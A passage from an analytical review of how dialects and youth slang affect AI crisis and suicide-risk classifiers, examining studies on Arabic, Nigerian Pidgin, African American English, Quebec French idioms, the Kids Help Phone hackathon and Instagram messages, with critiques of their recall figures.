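Studies in other languages often report one score for the whole language. For example, *AraDepSu* (Hassib, 2022) reports a recall of 88.5%, pooled across all dialects, for its best model at classifying Arabic tweets as depressed, suicidal or neutral.

Researchers can also lose dialect speakers while collecting data. *CARMA* (Mankarious and Zirikly, 2025) started with Arabic Reddit posts in which people mentioned a diagnosis. The search phrases covered Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian and Levantine, and Egyptian Arabic dominates the resulting dataset. A language filter then removed posts that were not in Arabic, which made up 30% of the posts by people with a diagnosis and 13% of the posts by the comparison group. People who had disclosed a diagnosis apparently switched to English more often, and a model trained on the filtered posts would learn little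 about this habit.

The suicide group in this dataset has only 36 users. The word "wash", which means "what" in Saudi and some other dialects, is significantly more common in the comparison group. The difference may reflect only where those 36 people came from, but a classifier could still learn to treat Saudi speech as a sign of safety. Some dialects have even less data. *A conceptual multi-agent architecture for mental health triage in post-conflict Arabic-speaking populations* describes Syrian Arabic as nearly absent from public benchmarks and argues that developers must build and test dialect handling before they make any claims that depend on it.

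Large models have become much better at understanding Arabic dialects. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI* reports that leading models chose culturally appropriate responses about 95% of the time across Modern Standard Arabic and 13 national dialects. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for crisis detection, because choosing a suitable reply is easier than recognising veiled distress.

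Olufadewa and colleagues recorded 432 spoken answers in Nigerian Pidgin from adults aged 18 to 40, using prompts based on the PHQ-9. Linguists, psychologists and native speakers labelled the transcripts for symptom severity and explained the idioms. The team trained three language models on most of the answers and tested them on 42.

| Model | F1 score for symptom severity | Self-harm answers escalated correctly |
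|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 60.9% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 74.5% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.1% | 100% |

The escalation figures are among the few that directly concern crisis responses in a non-standard variety. They come from a pilot, and Olufadewa and colleagues do not report how many answers involved self-harm. The test had no matching answers in standard English and no models without the Pidgin training, so it cannot show how much Pidgin lowers recall or how much of that loss the training recovered.

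Evidence on Spanish is more limited. In *Detecting Signs of Depression in Tweets in Spanish*, Leis, Ronzano and colleagues (2019) looked for language and behaviour that distinguish depressed users from others. This design does not show whether a detector works equally well for Mexican, Argentine and European Spanish.

### Toxicity and safety filters

Dialect tests of filters for toxic or unsafe content are larger and better controlled, though they are indirect evidence for crisis detection. Many have found false alarms. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, reports that a widely used toxicity model scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in standard American English. A filter that applies one threshold to everyone would therefore flag speakers of the dialect more often.

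A crisis classifier can make the opposite error because it also scores the form of a message instead of its meaning. In widely used toxicity datasets, features of African American English occur more often with the label "offensive", so a model learns to give messages containing them a higher score. In crisis datasets, the at-risk examples are mostly in standard language, so dialect expressions tend to leave the score unchanged or lower it, as in the earlier worked example. The direction of the error depends on which label the dialect appeared with in training, so a crisis classifier can also raise false alarms. Junias and colleagues describe a Hispanic participant whom their encoder wrongly classed as depressed, possibly because of informal phrases such as "normal kid stuff".

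In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that false alarms and missed harm share this cause and that developers should measure them together. They tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages on pairs of similarly worded messages, one harmful and one harmless. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling the two messages apart. One system raised the most false alarms and missed the most harm in the same language. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a safety company. The researchers acknowledge that there is still limited evidence of both errors affecting the same community.

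The problem can begin with the text used to train the underlying language model. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English from this text. A crisis classifier built on such a model therefore starts with less exposure to the dialect. Later training can add to the disadvantage. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models, which score chatbot replies during training, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream English.

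*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) is one of the clearest tests of missed content. The researchers had a language model rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image-generator prompts in five English dialects, then ran all versions through three text filters. One filter, NSFW-T, flagged 16% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 44% in Chicano English and 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service raised almost no false alarms in any version, but it missed some harmful prompts and caught a smaller share of them in every dialect than in standard English.

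| Variety | Recall, standard version | Recall, dialect version | Change in points | Change from matched typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 30.0% | 26.9% | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Chicano English | 30.0% | 28.2% | −1.9 | −0.3 |
| Singaporean English | 30.0% | 28.5% | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Indian English | 30.0% | 29.8% | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Jamaican English | 30.0% | 25.4% | −4.6 | −2.8 |
| Bavarian | 31.9% | 24.1% | −7.7 | Not tested |
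| Egyptian Arabic | 27.7% | 25.2% | −2.5 | Not tested |

The last column comes from a control for unfamiliar text in general. Kim and colleagues added random typos to each standard prompt until a language model's numerical representation of it had moved as far from the original as the dialect version's had. They conclude that the filters react to dialect itself. This is convincing for NSFW-T, but for OpenAI's service and Jamaican English, typos alone produced 2.8 of the 4.6 points lost, so much of that loss may come from unfamiliar spelling. The result for Indian English is also less reassuring than it looks, because the rewritten harmful prompts had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 is identical, and the rewriting may have changed too little to test the dialect.

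Kim and colleagues also retrained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T with different shares of dialect text. Without any dialect text, its false-alarm rates for the dialects differed from the rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When dialect made up just 1% of a training set of the same size, the difference fell to 0.1 points. The same language model wrote the dialect text for both training and testing, so real dialect would probably require more examples. The filter's recall was also almost equal across dialects before any dialect text was added, so the experiment demonstrates a remedy for false alarms but not for misses.

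A model can be consistent across dialects and still detect poorly. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested how three fairly small language models rated the toxicity of the same statements in 60 language varieties. On average, accuracy in a dialect differed from accuracy in the standard variety by about 4 points. But the models' ratings matched human ratings only 49% of the time, so they were about equally unreliable in both. Equal accuracy can also hide differences on individual messages, if a model gets some right only in the dialect and others only in the standard version.

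### Who labels the data

Annotators' knowledge and beliefs affect what a classifier learns. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive after learning that it was probably in African American English. They also cite a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

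In crisis data, the correction would often have to go the other way, from "no risk" to "at risk". Telling annotators which dialect they are reading may not be enough, since someone who has never heard "my head dey heavy" still won't know what it means. A dialect speaker can explain the phrase but may not know how much risk it implies, so Olufadewa and colleagues used both native speakers and psychologists. They did not train a second model on labels from people who don't speak Pidgin, so the benefit of their approach is unmeasured.

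### Separating dialect from other causes

A gap between groups does not by itself show that dialect is the cause, because the groups may also differ in how often they are at risk, what they write about or which platform they use. In the study of the teenage questionnaire, 0.55% of Black adolescents and 0.37% of White adolescents attempted suicide. A difference like this affects precision but does not by itself change recall. Recall can differ for other reasons besides dialect, for instance if one group's at-risk messages are more severe and so easier to detect.

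When scores come from separate datasets, the effect of dialect can't be separated from the effects of the data and the model. *Tackling toxicity in Arabic social media through advanced detection techniques* reports that hate and abuse detectors had a recall of 63% for Egyptian Arabic, 81% for Tunisian and 75% for Lebanese. But the Egyptian set had 1,101 comments from Twitter, while the Tunisian set had 6,477, mostly from Facebook and YouTube, and the best model was different for each dialect. Egyptian Arabic may therefore be no harder to classify than the others.

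Rai and colleagues removed some of these differences by matching users. Their Black and White participants had similar ages and gender balance, used the same platform and answered the same questionnaire. Matching cannot remove differences in what people choose to post in public, which is De Freitas's main objection.

A paired test removes differences in topic and risk by presenting the same message in two dialects. Suppose a classifier is run on both versions of 200 at-risk messages. It flags 150 in both versions, 24 only in the standard version, 6 only in the dialect version, and 20 in neither. Recall is 87% for the standard versions and 78% for the dialect versions. McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues also used, compares only the 30 messages with different outcomes. If dialect made no difference, these should split about evenly. The test statistic is (24 − 6)² / 30 = 10.8, and a split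 this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 tests.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that machine-made versions of the dialect underestimate the effects of real speech. Some researchers therefore involve people when rewriting text in a dialect. Alharbi, Ezzini and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Sentiment Analysis in Arabic Dialects*, translated hotel reviews into Saudi and Moroccan Arabic and validated the results. Faisal and colleagues asked a Bengali speaker from Dhaka to restate sentences in conversational language.

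Rewriting a standard-language message in dialect, however accurately, does not show how a dialect speaker would disclose distress. If the original mentions hopelessness, so does the rewritten version, even though some speakers would complain of headaches instead. Researchers could start with messages that at-risk dialect speakers wrote and have bilingual speakers translate them into the standard language. If a classifier flagged the translation but missed the original, the words or grammar would have caused the failure. If it missed both, the cause could be the way the person disclosed distress, which better knowledge of the dialect alone would not fix.

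## Quebec French

Quebec French is one of the few regional varieties with matching tests of local and standard expressions. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on 111 language models in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*. About two thirds of the models scored significantly better on expressions from France than on expressions from Quebec. The tests contain no crisis messages, so this evidence is indirect. The direct evidence comes from a few small projects connected with Kids Help Phone, Canada's national helpline for young people, and none reports a separate recall figure for French.

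### Differences from the French of France

Formal writing differs little between Quebec and France. Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) note in *QFrBLiMP*, a test of Quebec French grammar, that the two varieties have similar syntax and plurals. A classifier trained on French from France should therefore work on a carefully written message from Montreal. Casual messages are harder to classify because they contain more regional idioms, swear words, contractions and English.

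Quebec idioms often make little sense word by word. "Attache ta tuque avec de la broche" ("fasten your toque with wire") means "brace for what is coming". People in France would say "attache ta ceinture" ("fasten your seatbelt"). "Tiguidou!" means that something went extremely well. "Lâcher son fou" means to let loose and have fun, but "fou" on its own means "mad", so a model that interpreted the phrase word by word could misclassify a message about having fun as one about a breakdown.

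A classifier can miss people at risk when familiar words have a regional meaning. In France "je file" means "I'm off", while in Quebec "je file pas" means "I'm not feeling well". A model trained only on usage from France could interpret the Quebec phrase as a remark about not leaving. The words are common in both places, so nothing marks the message as unusual.

Quebec's best-known swear words, called *sacres*, come from the vocabulary of the Catholic Church, such as "tabarnak", from the word for tabernacle. People use them to express anger, as in "être en tabarnak" (to be furious), but also as intensifiers, as in "c'est bon en tabarnak" (it's very good). In a message about exhaustion, a *sacre* may only emphasize how exhausted the writer is. A model whose training data contains these words mostly in insults may classify the same message as hostile.

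Contractions can hide the subject of a sentence by merging it with the verb. In casual writing, for example, "je suis" ("I am") often becomes "chu". A detector with rules about who the subject is, like the Hong Kong system that Xu and colleagues built, would need to treat "chu" as a reference to the writer.

English words are common too. Many people in Quebec say "checker" where the Office québécois de la langue française, the province's language office, recommends "vérifier" ("to check"). Some young people also switch between French and English within a sentence. A system that identifies the language of a message and then passes it to an English or a French classifier could send such a sentence to the wrong one.

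Grammar tests do not show how well a model handles this casual French. The 1,761 sentence pairs in QFrBLiMP come from the language office's advice pages. Each pair has a correct sentence and one with a mistake, and a model scores a point if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Anglicisms count as mistakes. As *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) points out, the test measures whether a model has learned the office's norm, so a model can do well partly by assigning a low probability to everyday Quebec wording.

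A language model can do well on Quebec grammar but poorly on Quebec idioms. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Khan, Khoury and Kosseim, 2026) tested CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, on both. The model scored 89.2 out of 100 on the Quebec grammar test, where guessing would give about 50, and 27.5 on the Laval test of Quebec expressions, where guessing would give about 10.

### The Laval idiom tests

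Beauchemin and colleagues reasoned that a model can infer much of a dialect's grammar from the standard language, but not an idiom that grew out of local history and culture. They built three tests:

| Test | Contents | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| QFrCoRE | 4,633 Quebec expressions | Two printed dictionaries and a website |
| QFrCoRT | 171 Quebec words | Five online collections |
| MFrCoE | 4,938 expressions from France | A book of favourite expressions and a related website |

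Each item gave a model ten definitions, and the model had to return the number of the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the nine wrong definitions. A program rejected any that were too similar to the right answer and had a stronger model write replacements. The researchers then checked the results by hand. Some wrong answers seem to be based on the literal meaning of the words. For example, one acceptable wrong answer for an expression that means "to be furious" was about cooking a dish of boar meat.

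The researchers compared each model's accuracy on the two sets of expressions with a z-test, which divides the difference by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. In its usual form the calculation is:

z = (p_F − p_Q) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_F + 1/n_Q)]

Here p_F and p_Q are the model's accuracy on expressions from France and Quebec, n_F and n_Q are the numbers of questions, and p is its accuracy on all the questions together. Beauchemin and colleagues counted a difference as significant if z was above 3.29 or below −3.29, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 comparisons. With nearly 10,000 questions, a gap of only about 3.4 percentage points is significant for a model that gets about half the answers right.

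Of the 111 models, 73 (65.77%) did significantly better on expressions from France and 10 (9.01%) on expressions from Quebec. The other 28 showed no significant difference. Almost all of the ten that did better on Quebec expressions did poorly on both sets, scoring below 20% even on the Quebec one.

| Model | Quebec words | Quebec expressions | Expressions from France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
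| GPT-5.1 | 95.9% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 85.1% | 80.7% | 99.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 85.4% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| Mistral Large | 90.6% | 84.0% | 96.6% |
| Chocolatine 2 (14B) | 12.3% | 11.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.2% | 16.0% | 22.9% |
| Random choice | 12.3% | 9.9% | 10.4% |

Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, got 4.6% of the Quebec expressions wrong, almost five times its 1.0% error rate on expressions from France. This difference is far larger than chance would explain (z ≈ 10.9). Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on expressions from France but got nearly one in five Quebec expressions wrong.

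None of the eight models tuned for French scored above 80% on both Quebec tests, though 27 other models did. Chocolatine 2, one of the eight, was trained on English text machine-translated into standard French. It got 72% of the expressions from France right but did little better than chance on those from Quebec. Replacing a multilingual model with one tuned for French may therefore not help users in Quebec.

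The 43 models with reasoning abilities showed no advantage either and were spread almost evenly across the high, middle and low groups. Where the study tested a model both with and without reasoning, the reasoning version scored 2.8 points higher for Kimi K2 and 1.1 points higher for DeepSeek, but 1.7 points lower for Grok 4 Fast and 11.5 points lower for the largest Qwen3 model. The questions gave each expression without a surrounding message, so the models had little to reason from.

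The largest difference was between proprietary and open models. Proprietary models averaged 83% on Quebec expressions and 91% on Quebec words. Open models averaged 35% and 40%, even with the weakest group left out. Size explains part of the gap, because the researchers' own computers could not run models with more than about 32 billion parameters. Some much larger open models, run through outside services, matched the proprietary average. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, for example, both scored about 83%.

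Helpline conversations are sensitive. Beauchemin and colleagues point out that using a proprietary model usually means sending data to the company that runs it, which can rule it out for medical and other restricted uses. An organisation that keeps its messages on its own computers may have to use one of the smaller open models, which generally did worst on Quebec expressions.

### Problems with the scores

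Forty of the 111 models (36%) fell below the random baseline on at least one of the two Quebec tests, though the study's conclusion gives the share as over 40%. According to the study, training on standard French actively misleads these models, but the full results suggest that most of them are simply poor at French idioms in general. Only nine models scored below 9% on the Quebec expressions, and eight of those also scored below 10% on the expressions from France. If standard French were misleading those eight about Quebec idioms, they should have done better on idioms from France.

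Some models may have failed to answer in the required form. They had to give the number of the right definition, counting from zero, so a model that counted from one would get a question wrong even if it picked the right definition. The results also appear to list one model, Aya Expanse 8B, under two names, with scores of 0% and 67% on expressions from France. Guessing would give about 10%, so the 0% almost certainly reflects a technical failure.

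The scoring method can also change the result. CroissantLLM scored 10.6% on Quebec expressions in the Laval study, barely above guessing, but 27.5 when Khan and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to each definition instead of prompting it for a number. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since one is accuracy and the other an F1 score, but the difference suggests that the Laval method underestimates some small models.

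Format problems don't explain the gap for the stronger models, which answered both sets of questions well. The choice of expressions might explain part of it, because the French set comes largely from a collection of popular favourites, while the Quebec set comes mostly from dictionaries, which also record rarely used expressions. Beauchemin and colleagues did not test people on either set, so it is unclear how many of the Quebec expressions an average Quebecer would know. They plan to collect human scores.

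Other weaknesses could make the scores too high. Many of the expressions and their definitions are on public websites, so a model may have memorised the answers during training. GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong answers, which may have a recognisable style that could help models from the same family. However, GPT-4o-mini itself still missed 26% of the Quebec expressions.

The tests also leave out much of what makes casual Quebec French difficult. The researchers removed anglicisms from the list of Quebec words, and a dictionary definition gives little indication of how much a *sacre* changes the tone of a message. When Khan and colleagues trained nine models further on informal Quebec text, eight of them got worse at the Quebec expressions, possibly because the test contains traditional expressions that are more common in old novels than in online forums. If so, a high score is weak evidence that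 a model understands a 15-year-old in Laval.

The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from November 2025. *Lost in Translation*, which covers 23 French-language tasks, also reports that many models, including some leading reasoning models, fail at regional dialect. The leading models of 2026 may well do better, but they appear to have no published scores on these idiom tests.

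### The Kids Help Phone hackathon

In March 2026 Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, held a week-long hackathon with Kids Help Phone and the companies Bell and BUZZ HPC. According to Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health*, 333 people in 80 teams worked on safeguards for a Kids Help Phone chatbot that was still in development. In two write-ups, participants report crisis recall for their own systems, which handle both English and French.

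Lompo (2026) describes a classifier built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open language model. Lompo does not name the hackathon in the post, but the test set has the same number of conversations, and of high-risk conversations, as the set supplied for the event. The classifier gives each conversation nine scores, for signals such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse and bullying. A final logistic step combines them into one estimate of whether the young person needs urgent support. Simply taking the highest score would have treated a high score for testing the chatbot's limits like a high score for suicidal thoughts.

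The classifier found 37 of the 42 high-risk conversations in the test set, a recall of 88%. It also flagged 8 of the 52 conversations that were not high-risk. Because there were so few high-risk conversations, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 75% to 95%. "High-risk" covers more than suicide and self-harm, so recall for those alone could be higher or lower.

Lompo reviewed the five misses and argues that all were borderline. If so, the true recall may be higher. In one of the post's two examples, a young person is upset about a boyfriend and feels not good enough for him. In the other, a student is stressed about starting at a new school. But the post describes no similar review of the 37 hits. Some of them may have been just as borderline, and relabelling only the misses would improve any classifier's score.

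The test may also not have been fully independent. Lompo writes that the 94 test conversations played no part in training, but also that some training examples were rewritten from conversations in "a validation split". If that split included any of the test conversations, the result would be too favourable.

The second write-up, *Guardrail Design for the Kids Help Phone Virtual Assistant*, is by Lee, Chassé and colleagues, a team called Liminal. They had a language model play young people in 10,199 simulated conversations with the helpline's test chatbot. About 65% of these were meant to be in English, 20% in Quebec French and 15% in a mixture of the two. For the last two groups, the team instructed the model to use Quebec contractions and vocabulary. A language model then voted five times on the risk in each conversation, but a match with any of about 40 English and French crisis patterns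 overrode the vote. The team used the results to train a multilingual encoder classifier.

Lee and colleagues report a recall of 0.969 for their best system. A hybrid of the encoder and a language-model judge had a recall of 0.857 on the outside validation set supplied for the event. The second figure is more useful because those conversations did not come from the team's own simulator, though the set was not entirely new to the team. *Liminal* (2026), a team member's project page, describes a perfect but meaningless score from an early model the team trained on the event's seed data. The team also matched the length of its simulated conversations to those in the validation set.

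The precision and recall figures make it possible to work out how many conversations each system flagged:

| System | High-risk found, of 42 | Recall | False alarms, of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample classifier supplied for the event | 4 | 9.5% | 10 |
| Classifier trained on the sample data, low threshold | 42 | 100% | 52 |
| Liminal hybrid | 36 | 85.7% | 22 |
| Lompo's classifier | 37 | 88.1% | 8 |

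The two teams' recall was almost the same, since they differed by a single conversation. Lompo's classifier raised far fewer false alarms.

The Liminal report states on its summary page that the system caught all 42 high-risk cases in the validation set. The only run in the team's results that caught all 42 used a low threshold and flagged every conversation, including the 52 that were not high-risk, so it did not distinguish high-risk conversations from the rest.

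The report also compares its results with a baseline recall of 0.095, which it describes as catching fewer than one crisis in ten. This baseline is the sample classifier that the organisers supplied as a starting point, so the figure does not measure the recall of any system that protects Kids Help Phone's users. The baseline's printed F1 score of 0.167 is also wrong. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a precision of 0.286 and a recall of 0.095 give about 0.14.

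Neither write-up gives recall by language, so neither shows whether French-speaking users were more likely to be missed. The test set may also be too small to show it. If a third of the 42 high-risk conversations were in French, one more miss among those 14 would lower recall for French by about seven points.

Idiom scores are only indirect evidence about crisis detection. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored just 16% on Quebec expressions in the Laval study, yet after further training it detected 88% of the high-risk conversations. Those conversations may have been mostly in English or contained few regional expressions, or the rest of each conversation may have made the risk clear.

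Synthetic training data has another weakness in covering dialect. Both teams used a version of Mistral Large to write French conversations. In the idiom study, Mistral Large got 16% of Quebec expressions wrong, compared with 3% of those from France, and a model that misinterprets an expression is unlikely to use it correctly. The language model that labels the conversations may misinterpret the same expressions. Lompo also translated some of the French examples from English, so they express distress the way the English versions did.

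The Liminal team found another problem that classifier recall would not reveal. In its simulated conversations, the test chatbot answered French messages in English, even when the user plainly stated a wish to die. It also answered mixed-language messages in English. The team counted at least 1,128 failures of all kinds in the 10,199 conversations, and replies in the wrong language made up 63.7% of the failures, or about 720. If 35% of the conversations were in French or mixed, as planned, about one in five of those had this problem. The team reports that the chatbot did this "consistently", which is hard to reconcile with one in five unless the automatic count missed many cases. The chatbot was a prototype, so the finding does not describe the help that Kids Help Phone's human responders give in French.

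### Mila's guardrail

On 9 July 2026, Mila released an early version of a suicide prevention guardrail with ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open-source safety tools. The guardrail is a small BERT classifier that developers can run on an ordinary computer and add to any chatbot. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples held out from training. On a smaller set of handcrafted indirect and coded cases, recall was about 0.89.

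The guardrail checks each of the chatbot's replies separately, without reading the user's messages, for content that encourages suicide or helps someone attempt it. If a teenager describes suicidal thoughts in Quebec slang and the chatbot misunderstands and gives a cheerful answer about something else, the reply contains nothing for the guardrail to flag. The recall of 0.89 is therefore the share of dangerous replies that the guardrail caught, and it can't be compared with the 37 of 42 conversations that Lompo's classifier found.

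Both test sets also consist of examples written for testing, and ROOST lists checking that the guardrail works on real chatbot output as a remaining task. Mila (2026) expects later tools to assess longer conversations and users' own messages, and ROOST says multilingual versions are planned. The developers have published the prompts they used to generate the training data, so a team in Quebec could adapt them to local French, though it would still need people who know the dialect to check the generated text.

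University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* reports that after a year, Mila will judge the wider project by the number of situations in which its filters correctly detect distress and by the rate of false positives. The number of correct detections would rise if more people used the filters, even if the filters missed the same share of people in distress. To calculate recall, Mila would also need to know how many people in distress the filters missed. It would need separate counts for French and English to see whether Quebec French lowers recall.

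### What helplines have published

Kids Help Phone says it has used AI since 2018 to sort incoming texts so that people at high risk reach a responder within seconds. Badawi, Aitken and colleagues (2026) analysed 703,975 of the helpline's text conversations from 2018 to 2023 in *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies*. They used Llama 3 8B, an open model, partly because the helpline could run it on its own computers and keep the conversations private.

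The model wrote up to five short phrases describing the main issues in each conversation. Trained crisis responders reviewed the phrases for 129 conversations and judged 81% of them accurate. For finding conversations about bullying, a search based on the phrases was 70% accurate, compared with 25% for an analyst's keyword search. This difference suggests that many young people describe bullying without the words an adult would search for.

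This evidence is indirect, because the study did not measure how many at-risk conversations the model would flag, and Badawi and colleagues do not compare English with French. The idiom study gives some reason to check. In it, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model, understood 20% of Quebec expressions and 32% of expressions from France. Both scores are low, so a helpline using a model of this size might miss information in any casual French, and somewhat more in Quebec French.

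No published study appears to have compared classifiers' crisis recall on Quebec French and French from France. Kids Help Phone's archive might support part of such a comparison, because its responders label the issues in each conversation afterward, whether or not a classifier flagged it. Researchers would also need comparable conversations from a helpline in France, or people who know both varieties to rewrite the Quebec messages in French from France.

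## Youth slang and words that change meaning

A regional expression such as "je file pas" can keep its meaning for generations, so a classifier that learns it once can keep recognizing it. Youth slang changes faster, which leaves developers less time to update their classifiers. It causes false alarms when a joke contains old crisis words, and missed cases when a serious message contains new ones.

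### How false alarms lead to missed cases

When jokes set off too many alerts, staff can raise the threshold. In the earlier example of a million messages, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 left another 150 at-risk people undetected, many of whom may never have used slang.

Retraining can also lower recall. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 messages that contain "I'm dead" and find that 10 are serious. A classifier that learns this proportion correctly will score the phrase alone at 0.01, far below the threshold. It will miss anyone who uses the phrase seriously and gives no other sign of risk.

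The phrase is still useful evidence. Of the same million messages, 500, or 0.05%, came from people at risk. Among messages containing "I'm dead", the rate was 1%, which is 20 times as high, but such a message still needs other cues to reach the threshold. Once the system stops flagging the phrase, reviewers also see fewer messages from people who mean it, so fewer of these examples enter the next round of training data. Researchers do not appear to have measured the size of this feedback effect in a working crisis service.

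### Disclosures and exaggeration in private messages

Some of the best direct evidence comes from private Instagram messages that young people in the United States, aged 13 to 21, donated between 2020 and mid-2022. In *I'm gonna KMS* ("KMS" is a common abbreviation for "kill myself"), Ali, Qadir and colleagues (2024) searched 32,055 conversations for terms related to suicide and self-harm, including slang. They added conversations that participants or research assistants had marked as self-injury, read about 5,000 candidates and kept 1,224 conversations from 151 people. In most of these, people used the language of suicide to exaggerate or joke.

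In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on these conversations, which the earlier team had divided into 2,019 shorter exchanges. The best, a small encoder classifier called DistilBERT, detected whether a message mentioned suicide or self-harm with 99% accuracy and 98% recall. It distinguished between personal disclosures, talk about other people and exaggeration with 89% accuracy from single messages and 91% from whole exchanges, which usually contained 15 or 20 messages.

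| Label | Meaning | Exchanges | Recall, single message | Recall, whole exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | The writer's own suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 498 | 73% | 79% |
| Other | Someone else's experience | 259 | 78% | 95% |
| Hyperbole | A joke or exaggeration | 1,262 | 97% | 94% |

(The paper's text swaps the counts for "self" and "hyperbole", but the order given here matches its table and the earlier finding that most of the conversations were not serious.)

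Overall accuracy is high largely because the classifier was good at recognising hyperbole, the most common label. It mislabelled 27 of every 100 personal disclosures when given single messages, and 21 when given the whole exchange. Of the 83 errors that Qadir and colleagues list by type, 39 were personal disclosures labelled as hyperbole, and only 15 were hyperbole labelled as personal disclosure. One would expect this pattern from a model that has learned that such words are usually a joke.

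A service that sent alerts only for "self" would catch about 77% of personal disclosures, if the errors at the two steps are independent (0.98 × 0.79). Sending alerts for every mention would keep recall at 98%, but only about a quarter of the flagged exchanges would be personal disclosures. Qadir and colleagues suggest sending likely disclosures to a counsellor and responding to apparent exaggeration with a check-in or support from peers. Anyone wrongly classified as joking would then still get some response.

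Context corrected both missed risk and false alarms. In one exchange, the classifier labelled a statement of wanting to die as exaggeration until it was also given a friend's alarmed reply. In another, it labelled a remark about a cut as self-harm until it was given the laughter and explanation that followed. However, context improved recall more for talk about other people (17 points) than for personal disclosures (6 points). Chatbot conversations also lack a friend's reaction that could clarify what the user means.

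The exact figures are uncertain. Two researchers agreed well on which conversations were relevant (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the studies report no agreement figure for the three labels. The printed example of a disclosure that the classifier mistook for hyperbole comes from an exchange that seems to be about putting off work, so some of the 39 misses may be labelling mistakes. The "Self" label also covers past experiences and recovery, so its recall is an imperfect measure of how many people in current danger the classifier would find.

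The test may have been too easy as well. Qadir and colleagues roughly doubled their data with machine-generated paraphrases. They describe the test set as fully held out, but they also give doubled totals for the whole dataset. If paraphrases of test messages got into the training data, all the results are too high. The 98% recall also applies mainly to conversations that a keyword search could find. When the researchers removed the keywords, recall was still 95%, which suggests that the classifier also used the rest of the message. However, precision fell from 99% to 80%.

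Male participants used exaggerated suicide language more often than expected, and nonbinary participants made more personal disclosures. A classifier that treats exaggeration as harmless might therefore miss more boys who mean what they write. But the study does not report recall by sex, and only 30 of the 151 participants were male.

The choice of harmless training examples also affects how a classifier handles jokes. *Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for posts on a forum for 12- to 18-year-olds run by the Dutch helpline De Kindertelefoon. The best model had a recall of 91% and an F1 score of 0.96, but its F1 score was 0.88 on posts that used suicide-related language without disclosing the writer's own suicidal thoughts.

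Only 138 of the 1,438 harmless posts in this dataset were of that difficult kind. The researchers chose the other 1,300 at random from posts without certain tags and expressions, including "dead" and "kill". This made real disclosures less likely to end up among the harmless examples, but it also removed casual uses of those words. The F1 score of 0.96 therefore gives little indication of how the model would handle a teenager who writes "dead" to mean laughing hard.

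Blum and colleagues checked 200 of the random posts and found one real disclosure. At that rate, a forum with 37,000 posts could contain up to about 185 disclosures that use none of the listed expressions. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single post, but 185 is not negligible compared with the 569 disclosures in the dataset.

### One phrase in three contexts

The phrase "I'm dead" can mean that something is funny, that the speaker is in trouble or that the speaker expects to die. These invented examples show which cues help identify the meaning.

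| Before the phrase | After the phrase | Likely meaning | Main cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend shares a video of a cat missing a jump | The writer adds a skull emoji and the friend laughs | "That's very funny" | A funny subject and shared laughter |
| "I failed maths. When Mum finds out" | The friend replies that she'll calm down by dinner | "I'm in trouble" | A specific cause and a calm reply |
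| "They'd all be better off. This time next week" | The writer adds "lol" and the friend asks if they are safe | Possible suicide risk | A sense of being a burden, a time and a worried reply |

None of these cues is decisive. A skull emoji often means laughter, but a person in despair can use one too. Some people add "lol" to a serious message to make it easier to send. Fear of a parent's anger may be an ordinary worry about school or a sign of danger at home, so a classifier that labels the message "trouble" still needs the next few messages to distinguish between them.

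A calculation shows how cues can add up. It works with odds, the chance that the message is serious divided by the chance that it is not:

new odds = old odds × (how common the cue is in serious messages / how common it is in other messages)

Suppose 1% of messages containing "I'm dead" are serious, which is odds of 1 to 99. If a remark that others would be better off without the writer is 50 times as common in serious messages as in the rest, it raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of 34%. If the message also contains "lol", and "lol" is half as common in serious messages, the probability falls to 20%. A worried reply, if ten times as common after serious messages, then raises it to 72%, above a 50% threshold.

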